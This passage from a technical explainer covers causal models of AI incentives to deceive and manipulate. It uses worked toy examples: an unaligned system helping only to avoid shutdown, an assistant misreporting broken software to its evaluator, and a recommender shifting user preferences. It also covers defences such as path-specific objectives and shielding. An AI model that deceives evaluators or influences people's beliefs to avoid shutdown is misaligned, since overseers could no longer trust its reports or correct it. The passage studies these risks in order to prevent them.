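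To have an incentive to signal, the agent must have an incentive to influence another player's decision, and this incentive must vanish in a modified game where that player can observe the fact in question herself. The influence must therefore work through what she knows about the fact. The agent also has an incentive to deceive her if her actual decision differs from the one she would make after observing the fact.

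Ward and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a game about shutting down an AI system. The system is equally likely to be aligned with human preferences or not, and it knows which. It chooses whether to help, and a human who sees only this choice decides whether to shut it down. An aligned system gains 1 by helping and loses 1 by not helping, and these payoffs are reversed for an unaligned system. Either kind also gains 10 if the human leaves it on and loses 10 if she shuts it down. The human gains 1 for leaving an aligned system on or shutting an unaligned one down, and loses 1 otherwise.

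In the equilibrium they examine, the human shuts down any system that does not help, so aligned and unaligned systems both help. An unaligned system earns −1 + 10 = 9 by helping and 1 − 10 = −9 by refusing. If each kind followed its own preference, the human would shut the system down half the time, so the system has an incentive to influence her. If she could see whether a system was aligned, she would shut down every unaligned one whatever it did, and the influence would vanish. The system therefore has an incentive to signal. It also has an incentive to deceive, because in equilibrium she leaves unaligned systems running.

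The same steps work for the report example if the evaluator decides whether to release the software. Suppose she gains 1 for releasing working software or holding back broken software, while the assistant gains 1 if she releases it, plus the usual 0.2 from the log check. In one equilibrium, the assistant always reports "works" and she releases the software whenever she reads that. Her choice is rational even though the report is uninformative, because the software works 70% of the time. If she had inspected the software herself, she would have held it back in the 30% of cases where it was broken. The example therefore meets all the conditions for an incentive to deceive.

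If the assistant gains 1 whenever the evaluator's decision is right, honest reports and an evaluator who follows them form an equilibrium. The assistant still has an incentive to signal the state of the software, because a less honest policy would change the evaluator's decisions, and the reports would not influence her if she inspected the software herself. But she already decides as she would after an inspection, so the assistant has no incentive to deceive her. The instrumental control incentive does not distinguish an incentive to signal from an incentive to deceive.

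To gain this precision, the modeller needs both players' payoffs and has to find equilibria in both the original and modified games. The definitions also cover more than lying. An agent can have an incentive to influence something as a side effect of pursuing another goal, and Ward and colleagues count some side effects as deception. They also include a case in which an AI system denies a human access to information that the system itself lacks. Sahbane and colleagues define deception more narrowly, requiring the deceiver to cause the other's decision intentionally.

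### The link to intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test for intention uses the same kind of nested quantity as the incentive. Let $\pi^*$ be the assistant's policy of always reporting "works" and $\pi'$ the honest alternative. The assistant intends to influence the belief if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U_{B_{\pi^*}}] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U],$$

where $B_{\pi^*}$ is the belief that constant "works" reports produce. In the report example this is 1.2 ≥ 1.14. Carey's mirror-image test becomes

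$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{B_{\pi'}}] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U].$$

Here the inequality is 0.84 ≤ 0.90. The mirror-image test resembles the instrumental control incentive, since both start from the agent's actual policy and change only the belief. However, any difference in reward is enough for an incentive, whereas an intention requires a loss large enough to remove the policy's whole advantage over the alternative.

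The version in which the log check gives a reward of 2 has an incentive without a corresponding intention. Honesty is the optimal policy, with an average reward of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.7. The dishonest policy of always reporting "works" averages 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4. Giving the dishonest policy the beliefs that honesty produces would lower its average to 2.1, which is still below 2.7. Giving the honest policy the beliefs that always reporting "works" produces would raise its average to 3.0, so it would keep its advantage. Both tests fail, so the evaluator's belief is not the reason for preferring honesty to always reporting "works".

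Carey proves that both kinds of intention have the same graphical condition as the incentive, a directed path from the decision through the variable to a utility node. The proof reuses the fact that $U_{X_d}$ equals $U$ when there is no such path. Removing every path through the evaluator's belief therefore rules out an intention to influence it as well as an incentive, provided that the agent's model of the world also lacks these paths.

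### The impact incentive

The impact incentive from the 2025 revision by Carey and co-authors also covers side effects, which earn no reward. Carey's thesis defines a variable as having an impact incentive, relative to a baseline policy and a measure of distance, if every optimal policy moves the variable more than a chosen distance from the value it would have had under the baseline.

The graphical condition is weaker. It requires the decision to have a path to the variable and a path to a utility node, but these can be separate paths. If the decision has no path to the variable, no policy can change the variable. If the decision has no path to any utility node, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, so an optimal policy does not have to change the variable.

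For example, in the version where only the log check gives reward, the evaluator's belief has no effect on the reward, so there is no instrumental control incentive. The optimal policy can still change her belief, because it is honest and she believes honest reports. Whether it does depends on which baseline the modeller chooses. It changes her belief in the 70% of cases where the software works if the baseline always reports "broken", but in no cases if the baseline is honest.

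The impact incentive is also less sensitive to how the modeller draws the agent. Carey considers Q-learning, which learns to estimate the reward for each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. As in the actor-critic case, the instrumental control incentive on the future state disappears if only the part that picks actions counts as the agent. The graph allows an impact incentive on that state either way.

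One proposal for limiting an agent's impact subtracts a penalty from the reward when a variable moves away from its baseline value. This puts the variable on a path to the reward, so the agent gains an instrumental control incentive to keep it near the baseline. Whether that is acceptable depends on the variable. If the variable is a person's opinions, for example, the agent has a reason to interfere with other influences on that person.

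### Strength of the incentive and imperfect training

The graph cannot show how strong an incentive is, as *Agent Incentives* acknowledges. The difference between the two sides of the definition does not measure the gain from lying. In the original example, the two sides differ by 1 when the software is broken, but a false report earns only 0.8 more than a true one because it forfeits the log bonus. To find out how large a bonus would make honesty the better policy, a designer has to compare whole policies. Everitt, Fox and colleagues list measuring an agent's degree of influence as a question for future work.

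The definition also requires its condition to hold for every optimal policy, so it can miss an incentive to deceive when several policies tie. Suppose the assistant earns 1 if the evaluator believes the software works, if the log check finds the report true, or if both happen. When the software is broken, a lie earns 1 through the evaluator's belief and an honest report earns 1 through the log check. Always reporting "works" and always reporting honestly are therefore both optimal. The honest policy doesn't depend on the belief, because the log check already gives it the full reward, so there is no instrumental control incentive under the definition. Training could still produce the policy that lies, which would earn all its reward through a false belief when the software is broken.

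The graphical test still flags this case, because the path *R* → *B* → *U* remains. When no path runs through the belief, neither ties nor imperfect training matter, because the proof that $U_{X_d}$ equals $U$ holds for any policy, including that of a half-trained assistant. Side effects can still do harm, and the result depends on a correct diagram in which no other rule adapts to the assistant's policy. Within those limits, changing the objective until no path runs through the belief gives a stronger assurance than calculating that the incentive happens to be absent.

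## Deciding which influence on a person to rule out

A path from a system's decision through a person's belief to the reward is not always a fault. A tutoring system, for example, can be rewarded for teaching only through such a path. The modeller therefore has to decide which influences on the person should no longer be rewarded before she rewrites the objective.

### Delicate states

Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for delicate states, which are both subtle and manipulable. A state is subtle if a reward for it is hard to specify, and manipulable if an agent can easily cause harm by deliberately acting on it. The political beliefs of a recommender's users are both. The recommender's use of network bandwidth is not subtle, because its developers may know exactly what price to put on it.

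Removing an agent's incentive to influence a delicate state makes the agent safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that an agent without that incentive is unlikely to harm it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They draw the same contrast in computer security. Requiring a user to type a phrase before deleting a project makes accidental deletion unlikely but doesn't hinder an attacker, whereas a secret password guards against both accidents and attacks.

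Stability is hard to prove because a manipulable state is by definition open to harm from some actions, and an agent could take those actions for unrelated reasons. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them from many directions. In their simulated recommender, however, user preferences were not stable.

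### Five reasons why a better reward may not help

Farquhar and colleagues give five reasons why a state can be subtle. One is that its possible values may not be ordered. For example, a news recommender could move its users' political views to the left or to the right, and its developers have no neutral ranking of the results. Even if they had one, it might be unethical to build it into the system.

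In other cases an order exists but is too vague to write down. Most people would agree that an evaluator should trust an AI assistant neither blindly nor too little, but few would rely on a developer to turn this into a formula that works for every evaluator and task.

A precise reward can also be unenforceable, because the agent can change whatever enforces it. Suppose an evaluator subtracts 5 points whenever she believes that a report has misled her. An assistant loses no points if it misleads her without her suspecting it.

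Some rewards are illegal. For example, an assistant that writes about companies could move a share price by changing what investors believe, and rewarding it for moving the price might amount to market manipulation.

Finally, developers may leave a state out of the reward because another part of a larger system depends on it. For example, if a company uses the evaluator's opinion of the assistant to decide whether to keep the assistant, that opinion is a poor guide once the assistant is working to improve the evaluator's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues mention judges, who may have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

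In all five cases, leaving the delicate state out of the reward formula is not enough, because the state can still affect something that earns reward. For example, opinions can affect clicks.

These reasons help a modeller decide whether a state is delicate, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this remains a complicated ethical choice. The report example is a borderline case. A correct belief about the software is easy to define and clearly better than a wrong one. But developers can reward correct beliefs only if they can find out whether the software works, and they may be using the assistant because they can't.

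### Explaining and deceiving along the same arrow

True and false reports both affect the evaluator's belief through the arrow *R* → *B*. If the modeller stops giving credit for effects along this arrow, the assistant gains nothing by either deceiving or informing the evaluator. Its behaviour then depends on the remaining reward. In the original example, the log check still gives a reward of 0.2 for a true report, so the assistant does best by reporting honestly. Without the log check, every report would earn the same reward, and the assistant would have no reason to prefer a true one.

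Sahbane and colleagues studied both situations with two small games. One is the war game described earlier. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9, and it gains 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for taking the action that suits its type. The opponent gains 1 for attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one, and it attacks only when the signaller retreats.

A signaller that always defends earns 3 when strong and 2 when weak, for an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. When weak, an honest signaller retreats, is attacked and earns only 1, so its average is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. Deception therefore earns slightly more, and ordinary training produces the deceptive policy.

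For the path-specific objective, Sahbane and colleagues removed the arrow from the signaller's decision to the opponent's decision during training. The opponent then attacks with probability *q* whatever the signaller does. The signaller expects 2(1 − *q*) from the opponent's behaviour whichever action it takes, plus 1 if its action suits its type. So it learns the honest policy, which is to defend when strong and retreat when weak.

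The signaller is honest because the remaining reward happens to be higher for honest behaviour. If a weak signaller also gained 1 for defending, the same training would teach it to defend every time. The opponent would still mistake weak signallers for strong ones, although the signaller would no longer be trying to cause that mistake.

In the second game, the signaller sees a number *X*, which is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and a variable *Y*, which is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. It sends one of the three numbers to another player, who sees neither variable and tries to guess *X*. The signaller gets a reward when the guess is right, but when *Y* is 1 it gets a larger reward if the other player guesses the next number up (with 0 following 2). The honest policy always sends *X*, while the deceptive policy sends *X* when *Y* is 0 and the next number when *Y* is 1. Because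 the deceptive signal still matches *X* 90% of the time, the other player's best strategy is to guess the number it receives.

Suppose the signaller gets a reward of 1 for a right guess and 2 for the wrong guess it sometimes wants. Honesty then earns 1 on average, and deception earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. All of this reward comes through the other player's guess. Removing the arrow to that guess during training prevents the deception, but it also removes the reason to send a useful signal. Every signal then earns the same, so the agent learns nothing. If it ends up sending numbers at random, it earns only 0.4 on average in the real game.

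### Splitting the belief into finer variables

A modeller can keep useful influence by replacing the belief node with several nodes. For example, an evaluator's rating might depend on what she believes about the software and on how much she likes the assistant. With a node for each, the modeller can rule out the path through liking and keep the path through belief. The assistant then gets no credit for flattery that works by making her like it, but still gets credit for explaining. This separation fails if flattery also makes her more likely to believe the report, because that effect follows the path through belief.

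Using finer nodes does not separate true reports from false ones, since both change the same belief. The difference is whether that belief matches the software. Ward and colleagues call a policy truthful if the other player always acts as though she had seen the fact herself. They prove that, in a two-player game, an agent with an incentive to signal a fact has an incentive to deceive about it exactly when its policy is not truthful. Truthfulness depends on the whole policy, so the modeller cannot guarantee it by removing an arrow.

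She can instead change how the objective scores the outcome. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, mention an objective that scores the outcome as the person would if her beliefs were correct. If the evaluator releases the software whenever she believes that it works, this objective in effect rewards the assistant when her belief is correct, so the assistant does best by being honest.

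To use this objective, the developers need to know the truth during training. They could know it by testing the assistant on software in which they had planted faults. For a political opinion, there may be no correct belief to use in the objective. Carroll and colleagues add that existing methods for learning what people want do not cleanly separate preferences from beliefs, moods and biases, and that separating them always involves value judgements.

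### Forbidding deceptive policies directly

Sahbane and colleagues propose shielding as an alternative to removing the arrow. A shield is a monitor that rejects unsafe behaviour and substitutes something safe. Their version examines whole policies during training, starting from a reference policy that the developers know to be safe. Whenever training finds a policy that scores higher, the shield checks it for deception. If the new policy passes, it becomes the reference. Otherwise, the old one stays.

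The check applies the behavioural definition of deception to a given proposition in every setting of the game, meaning every combination of values that chance can produce. A policy fails if any setting meets all the definition's conditions. An honest signaller passes even though it influences the other player on purpose, because the resulting belief is true.

| Training | War game | Number game |
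|---|---|---|
| no safeguard | deceptive, highest reward | deceptive, highest reward |
| path-specific objective | best honest policy | not deceptive, but learns nothing |
| shielding | best honest policy | best honest policy |

Shielding does better in the number game because it rejects only the deceptive policy and keeps the reward for informing the other player. Its requirements are much harder to meet outside small games. The war game has two settings and the number game has six, but an assistant that reported on 30 features of a program, each working or broken, would have more than a billion. Sahbane and colleagues suggest checking a random sample when there are too many settings. But if a policy deceives in one setting in 1,000, a random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of missing the deception.

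The developers also need a safe policy to start from, and Sahbane and colleagues don't know whether the procedure reliably reaches good policies from there. Their experiments use single-step games and hold the other player's policy fixed. With a human evaluator, the check would need an accurate model of how she responds to each report, and it would cover only the propositions the developers thought to test.

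A shield also leaves the objective unchanged, so deception still earns more reward. If the check wrongly passes a deceptive policy, training will favor it. Under the path-specific objective, deceiving the other player earns no extra reward, so training doesn't favor policies that exploit gaps in a check.

### Influence that people want

Ruling out influence can remove a system's purpose. Carroll and colleagues point out that beneficial influence may be the main thing an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot offers. To study such cases, they model a person whose "cognitive state", including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, can change in response to what the AI system does. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same action can be good according to one of her reward functions and bad according to another.

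In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob values doing nothing at 10 per step and the conspiracy content at −100. Seeing the content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values doing nothing at −100 and the content at 100. If the system is rewarded with Bob's current rating at each of three steps, it gets 30 for doing nothing throughout and −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 for showing him the content every time. The original Bob would rate three steps of the content at −300 in total, and the converted Bob would rate them at 300.

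Carroll and colleagues then give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge beforehand, but once she has energy she is glad of it and wants more. Many people would object to converting Bob and approve of nudging Diana, yet the two models are mathematically identical, so no general rule based only on the states, actions and rewards can treat them differently. More detailed models might capture what makes the cases different, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could identify and measure everything relevant in practice.

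A third example involves Derek, who wants to be a poet but isn't trying to become one. An AI assistant could motivate him, but he would dislike a poet's life once he had it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and the table gives the behaviour that six of them favour.

| Whose ratings count | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| the person at each moment | convert | leave alone | nudge |
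| the person at the end | convert | encourage until the last step | nudge |
| the person at the start | leave alone | encourage | leave alone |
| the person as they would have been without the AI | leave alone | encourage | leave alone |
| the person at each moment, with no influence allowed | leave alone | leave alone | leave alone |
| every version of the person the AI could bring about | leave alone | leave alone | leave alone |

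None of these objectives both leaves Bob and Derek alone and nudges Diana. Carroll and colleagues place path-specific objectives in the row for the person as they would have been without the AI. Derek would have kept his ambition, so this objective rewards the system for making him a poet and ignores his later unhappiness. The system gets no reward for his change of heart, but the change is still a side effect of what the system is rewarded for. Carroll and colleagues therefore use a broader definition of influence incentives that includes side effects and does not rely on stability.

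The last row is ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose. It accepts a policy only if every reachable version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction. It then picks an accepted policy that no other accepted policy improves on for one version of the person without being worse for another. This allows some influence, but they concede that in many domains inaction may be the only policy that qualifies.

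ParetoUD can also allow questionable influence. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so a system can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. ParetoUD allows this, although they find the case hard to judge.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

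Changes in factual belief are easier to handle than changes in values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a 2024 paper, describes systems that aim at what a person would prefer if she were better informed. If a misleading report made an evaluator want to release broken software, such a system would treat her as wanting to hold it back. The paper notes that this doesn't help when her informed preferences change, because avoiding manipulation then requires saying which changes in values are legitimate.

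Deliberation is one possible sign that an influence is legitimate. According to *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), an AI system should follow a change in a person's moral preferences if their later decisions reflect well-formed views, but might ignore a change that happened because they stopped considering all the information in front of them. Ignoring every change also has a drawback. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system closely aligned with its users' past preferences will fit them less and less well as their environment changes.

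Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reject the goal of preventing influence altogether. They argue that people form preferences partly through using tools and dealing with others, so a system that interacts with people will inevitably affect what they want. They also object that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, but this is true only of its first condition, since inaction fails the second whenever another policy is better for one version of the person and worse for none. Carroll and colleagues share Kanwal and Tran's practical objection that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing.

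Kanwal and Tran instead propose limits on influence, which they sketch mathematically. One limit caps the total conflict over time between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. Another, called reflective endorsement, caps her dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, judged by her final preferences. Bob's conversion would pass that test, because afterwards he is glad the system showed him conspiracy theories. Other limits, such as one on how far the system may shift his beliefs, would have to prevent the conversion, and setting their numerical values is again a moral choice.

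## Writing an objective that ignores the ruled-out path

The developers of the report assistant can change the number that training maximizes, even though they cannot stop its reports from influencing the evaluator and may still need her feedback. The evaluator still reads the assistant's actual reports, but training scores each report as though she had read a different one. This method comes from research on measuring causal effects.

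### Effects along chosen paths

In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), Pearl discusses a drug that gives some patients headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, and aspirin may change how well the drug works. The manufacturer is thinking of removing the side effect and wants to know whether the drug would still help people.

To answer this question, researchers would have to give each patient the drug but keep her aspirin intake at what it would have been without the drug. Pearl calls the resulting change in her health the natural direct effect. If researchers instead give every patient the same dose of aspirin, chosen by them, they measure a controlled direct effect. That does not answer the question, because people also take aspirin for headaches that the drug did not cause. The two effects can differ. If a patient takes aspirin only when she takes the drug, and the drug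 helps her only in combination with aspirin, the natural direct effect is zero, but the controlled direct effect is positive when the researchers fix her aspirin at a normal dose.

Another of Pearl's examples is closer to deception. A firm wants to know what a decision would be worth if the firm hid it from a competitor. The decision then has all its usual effects, except that the competitor behaves as if the firm had never made it. A path-specific objective treats the evaluator's belief the same way as the competitor's behavior.

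Pearl extends the idea to any set of paths. The analyst chooses which arrows may carry the effect, and a reference value to compare the new value with. Each variable's equation then receives the new values of its direct causes along the permitted arrows and their reference values along all the others. The path-specific effect is the outcome in this modified model minus the outcome under the reference value. *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017), which applies the method to discrimination, describes it as "turning the treatment off" along the paths that are not of interest.

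An example shows why the definition works with arrows and not with whole variables. Let *Z* = *X*, *W* = *Z* + *X* and *Y* = 2*Z* + 3*W*. When *X* rises from 0 to 1, *Z* rises from 0 to 1, *W* from 0 to 2 and *Y* from 0 to 8. To find how much of the increase in *Y* travels along *X* → *Z* → *W* → *Y*, we let the change pass through only those three arrows. The equation for *W* then uses the new *Z* (1) and the old *X* (0), so *W* = 1. The equation for *Y* uses this *W* and the old *Z* (0), so *Y* = 3. The path therefore accounts for 3 of the 8 units. Fixing *Z* at a single value cannot isolate this path, because the equation for *W* needs the new *Z* and the equation for *Y* needs the old one.

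### The definition

Pearl's aim was to measure effects. Farquhar and colleagues use the same quantity as something for an agent to maximize. Their path-specific objective for an action $a$ depends on the subgraph $G'$ of permitted arrows, a default action $\bar a$, and a policy $\pi$ for the agent's later actions. With the noise terms at the values $\epsilon$, the action's score is

$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\epsilon) = \mathrm{SE}_{G'}(a, \bar a;\, \mathcal{U}, \epsilon),$$

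where $\mathcal{U}$ is the total reward and SE is the path-specific effect of choosing $a$ instead of $\bar a$. The formula needs $\pi$ because the reward also depends on what the agent does later. Farquhar and colleagues use the policy that the agent currently expects to follow.

In the report example, every arrow is permitted except *R* → *B*. Developers who can simulate the evaluator could compute the score of a report as follows:

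1. Simulate the default report, and record the evaluator's belief and the total reward.
2. Simulate the assistant's actual report with the same software and the same noise terms, but put the recorded belief into the reward equation.
3. Subtract the total reward of step 1 from that of step 2.

The two simulations must use the same noise terms, so that an evaluator who is trusting in one is also trusting in the other. In *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues draw the calculation as a twin diagram, with one copy of the world for each action. The calculation also fits the earlier picture of an agent with two copies of its decision. The objective fixes the evaluator's copy of the report at the default and lets the assistant choose only the copy that goes to the log check.

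If the modeller permits every arrow, the score is the ordinary reward minus a constant, and training proceeds as usual.

### Several decisions

An agent that acts repeatedly can influence a person's beliefs indirectly. Suppose the assistant saves a draft in a shared folder, and the evaluator opens the folder a week later. The assistant's action affects her belief through the folder, so removing only the direct arrow from the action to her belief would leave this path in place.

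To cover such cases, Farquhar and colleagues divide the state of the world at each step $t$ into a delicate state $Z_t$ and an ordinary state, written $O_t$ here. The agent's action $A_t$ can affect both states at the next step, each state can affect the other, and the reward can depend on everything. From the current step onwards, the subgraph leaves out the arrows into the delicate state from actions ($A_t \rightarrow Z_{t+1}$) and from the ordinary state ($O_t \rightarrow Z_{t+1}$). It keeps all the arrows out of the delicate state.

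When an arrow is left out, the evaluator's belief still depends on the folder. By Pearl's rule, it responds to what the folder would have contained after the default action. Her belief can also still affect the reward and the rest of the world. The objective excludes only the effect of the assistant's choice on her belief.

### The proposition and its proof

Proposition 1 of Farquhar and colleagues has two parts. The subgraph allows no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state, and the path-specific objective takes a simple form:

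$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\epsilon) = \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}(\epsilon) \quad \text{up to a constant.}$$

The right side is the total reward that would follow from action $a$ and later policy $\pi$ if the delicate state had, at every step, the value it would have had after the default action. The constant is the reward for the default action. It is the same for every candidate action, so it does not affect which one scores best.

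The part about incentives follows from the graphical test, because once the arrows into the delicate state are gone, no directed path leads from the agent's action to any later delicate state. (*MONA* (2025) uses the same test to show that its training scheme gives an agent no incentive to control states beyond the immediate result of its action.)

To derive the formula, the proof fills in $\pi$ for all later decisions, leaving only the current action open. By Pearl's definition, the path-specific effect of $a$ is its total effect in the modified model, meaning the reward under $a$ minus the reward under $\bar a$ in that model. The action cannot affect the delicate state there, so the delicate state keeps its default values $Z_{\bar a}$. Every equation that depends on the delicate state uses these values, and all other variables respond to $a$ as usual. Adding up the reward gives the right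 side of the formula, and the reward under $\bar a$ is the constant.

The real world still contains the arrows that the subgraph leaves out, but an agent that maximizes the path-specific objective there chooses the same actions as one that maximizes ordinary reward in the modified model. Farquhar and colleagues therefore read the agent's incentives from the modified diagram, which has no path through the delicate state.

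This objective guarantees that no part of an action's score comes from the action's effect on the delicate state. Like any result of the graphical test, the guarantee holds whatever the equations are but requires a correct diagram. It also requires default values that the agent's action cannot affect.

As Farquhar and colleagues note, the resulting policy may still change the delicate state systematically as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues give the extreme case of an objective that rewards an agent only for acting as randomly as possible. People's preferences don't affect this reward, but random actions can still change those preferences. Armstrong and Gorman's post *Counterfactual control incentives* raises a related problem. As Farquhar and colleagues describe it, if the delicate state shares information with what earns reward, an agent may influence that state systematically without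 any incentive to do so.

### The report example

If the default action is an honest report, the evaluator's belief enters the score as "works" when the software works and "broken" when it doesn't, whatever the assistant writes. The table leaves out the constant.

| Software | Belief used in the score | Score for reporting "works" | Score for reporting "broken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | "works" | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 1 + 0 = 1.0 |
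| broken | "broken" | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 |

The true report scores 0.2 more than the false one in both rows, so the best policy is honest. The path-specific objective leaves out the gain of 1 that a false report about broken software previously received through the evaluator's belief, but still counts the loss of 0.2 from the log check.

In this example, the reward from the belief and the reward from the log check are added together. A different default report would change both scores in each row by the same amount, so honesty would still score higher. When the two parts of a reward interact, the choice of default can change which action is best.

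Training with the new objective loses the 0.24 of average ordinary reward that the original assistant gained by misreporting broken software. Developers should expect this drop. If they trained several assistants with the path-specific objective and then kept the one with the highest ordinary reward, they would be selecting for deception again.

Honesty scores highest here only because of the log check. Without it, both reports score 1 when the software works and 0 when it is broken, so all four of the assistant's deterministic policies average 0.7. The objective then favours none of them, and the assistant's behaviour will depend on accidents of training such as its starting point.

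Indifference also means that very small rewards can determine what the assistant does. Suppose a report of "broken" requires a written explanation, and the developers subtract 0.01 from the reward for the extra text. The assistant now does best by always reporting "works". This misinforms the evaluator in 30% of cases, as often as under the original reward, although the assistant sends the false reports only to avoid the 0.01 penalty. Before using the objective, a modeller should therefore check what the permitted paths reward, because at least one of them must reward honesty if she wants the assistant to be honest.

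### The barging example

Farquhar and colleagues test the objective in a small simulated world where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is so slow that the agent gets a reward of only 1. The short path would give a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward in itself but clears the short path. The delicate state is the person's position, either on the path or in the river.

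An agent trained on ordinary reward barges the person into the river and takes the short path, for a total of 10. For the path-specific objective, Farquhar and colleagues score every plan as though the person stayed where she is now. If she is on the short path, that path scores 0 even if the agent barges her off it, because the calculation still treats her as in the way. The long path scores 1, so the agent takes it.

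Barging first and then taking the long path would also score 1, but later. If delay does any harm, such as letting ice cream melt, going straight to the long path is the better plan. If delay did no harm, the agent would be indifferent about barging, much like the report assistant without a log check.

Farquhar and colleagues also test an agent that takes a random action with probability 0.1 at each step. They compare all three agents on a corrected reward, which subtracts 11 for barging and represents what the designers really want.

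| Agent | Behaviour | Ordinary reward | Path-specific score | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained on ordinary reward | barges, then takes the short path | 10 | not applicable | −1 |
| path-specific | takes the long path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| path-specific, with random slips | takes the long path unless a slip clears the short one | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The ordinary reward of 1.43 comes from the rare occasions when the agent barges by accident. The person is then in the river when the agent makes its next decision, so it takes the short path and usually collects 10. If each slip is equally likely to produce either of the two unintended actions, an exact calculation gives an average of about 1.45, close to the reported figure.

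Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty for barging would have solved this problem without causal analysis. The example shows how the objective works, but it is too simple to show that the method is needed.

### Responding to changes the agent did not seek

The agent takes the short path after a slip because the objective starts afresh at each decision, holding the person's position at its current value. Once she is in the river, that value is "river", so the short path scores 10 and the long path 1. The agent would do the same if she had fallen in or gone for a swim. It never gains by putting her in the river, because while she is on the path, the objective scores its plans as though she will stay on the path.

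Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often desirable. An agent that never took the short path would do worse after a slip, even on the corrected reward, because it would miss the ice cream after already causing the harm. Likewise, an assistant should be able to adapt when an evaluator changes her mind for her own reasons.

The same flexibility is less attractive in the earlier example of a system that picks posts, where seeing one provocative post makes the user more likely to click on the next. If the objective holds her opinions at their current value, the system starts with calm posts, since it gets no credit for making provocative ones more appealing. But if she has already seen a provocative post on another site, a provocative post scores 0.9 and a calm one 0.5, so the system shows her provocative posts from then on. It had no incentive to change her opinions, but it exploits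 the change and may well reinforce it.

According to Ward, Everitt and colleagues, one drawback of path-specific objectives is that they do not help against feedback such as echo chambers and filter bubbles, in which a system and its user keep reinforcing each other's choices.

### Penalties and constant states

The impact penalties described earlier are another way to protect a delicate state. In the report example, developers could subtract a penalty whenever the evaluator's belief differs from what an honest report would have produced. When the software is broken, a false report earns 1 minus the penalty and a true one earns 0.2, so the penalty deters lying only if it exceeds 0.8. A path-specific objective doesn't require developers to choose a penalty size, because it removes the gain from the false belief.

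A penalty also gives the agent a reason to influence the delicate state, as does an instruction to keep the state constant. Suppose the person on the path decides to go for a swim, and the agent can hold her back without losing any reward. If the agent loses 11 whenever she ends up in the river, letting her swim and taking the short path earns 10 − 11 = −1. Holding her back and taking the long path earns 1, so the agent holds her back. An agent with the path-specific objective gains nothing by interfering. If the person is in the water at its next decision, it takes the short path.

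The designers could measure the penalty against what would have happened without the agent. She would have gone swimming anyway, so the agent would no longer be penalized for her swim. But the agent would still have an incentive to control the delicate state. Ward, Everitt and colleagues give the example of a recommender that tries to stop a user from developing new interests, because these might move her preferences away from the baseline. They call such penalties impact measures and say that these "try not to influence", whereas path-specific objectives "don't try to influence".

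An agent that doesn't try to influence a state won't try to repair it either. If the person ended up in the river by accident, a penalty for every step she spent there would give the agent a reason to pull her out if it could. The path-specific objective gives it no such reason, so it would go and get the ice cream instead. Ward, Everitt and colleagues suggest combining path-specific objectives with other techniques to deal with harmful feedback, but they warn that adding an impact measure would bring back some of the bad incentives.

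## Estimating what the person would have believed anyway

The path-specific objective scores a report using the belief the evaluator would have held after the default action. If she has read the actual report, nobody can observe that belief directly. The developers have to choose a default and estimate what she would have believed under it.

### Three ways to fill in the belief

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three kinds of baseline. To compare them, suppose an evaluator tested the software last month and believes it is broken. The developers have since repaired it, and the assistant is about to send the first of its weekly reports.

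A policy baseline simulates what would happen if a trusted policy acted in the agent's place. If that policy reports honestly, the simulated evaluator reads that the software works and believes it, so the filled-in belief is "works". Farquhar and colleagues consider this the most principled option. It suits tasks that developers can simulate in full, including the person's reactions, but it goes wrong when the simulated person reacts differently from the real one. To use an honest baseline, developers must also know whether the software works, at least during training. If they don't, they can choose a default that doesn't require knowing, such as sending no report.

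A state baseline uses a rule for how the belief usually changes, without using the policy. Suppose records show that each week 20% of evaluators who think a program is broken change their minds, and that none change back. For an evaluator who starts out thinking the program is broken, the filled-in belief is then "works" with probability 0.2 after one week and 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59 after four. The developers need good records but no simulator. The rule can be wrong about a particular case because the usual rate doesn't account for events such as last week's repair. If the records come from people whom an earlier system had persuaded, the usual rate also includes the effect of that persuasion.

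The simplest option is to assume the belief keeps its present value, "broken", in every future week. The developers only have to measure it once, before the assistant acts. This suits short tasks and beliefs that change slowly. In the invented case, it is a poor estimate after four weeks, because 59% of such evaluators would have changed their minds by then anyway. But in Farquhar and colleagues' recommender experiment, all three baselines gave similar results.

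### The filled-in value may not depend on the action

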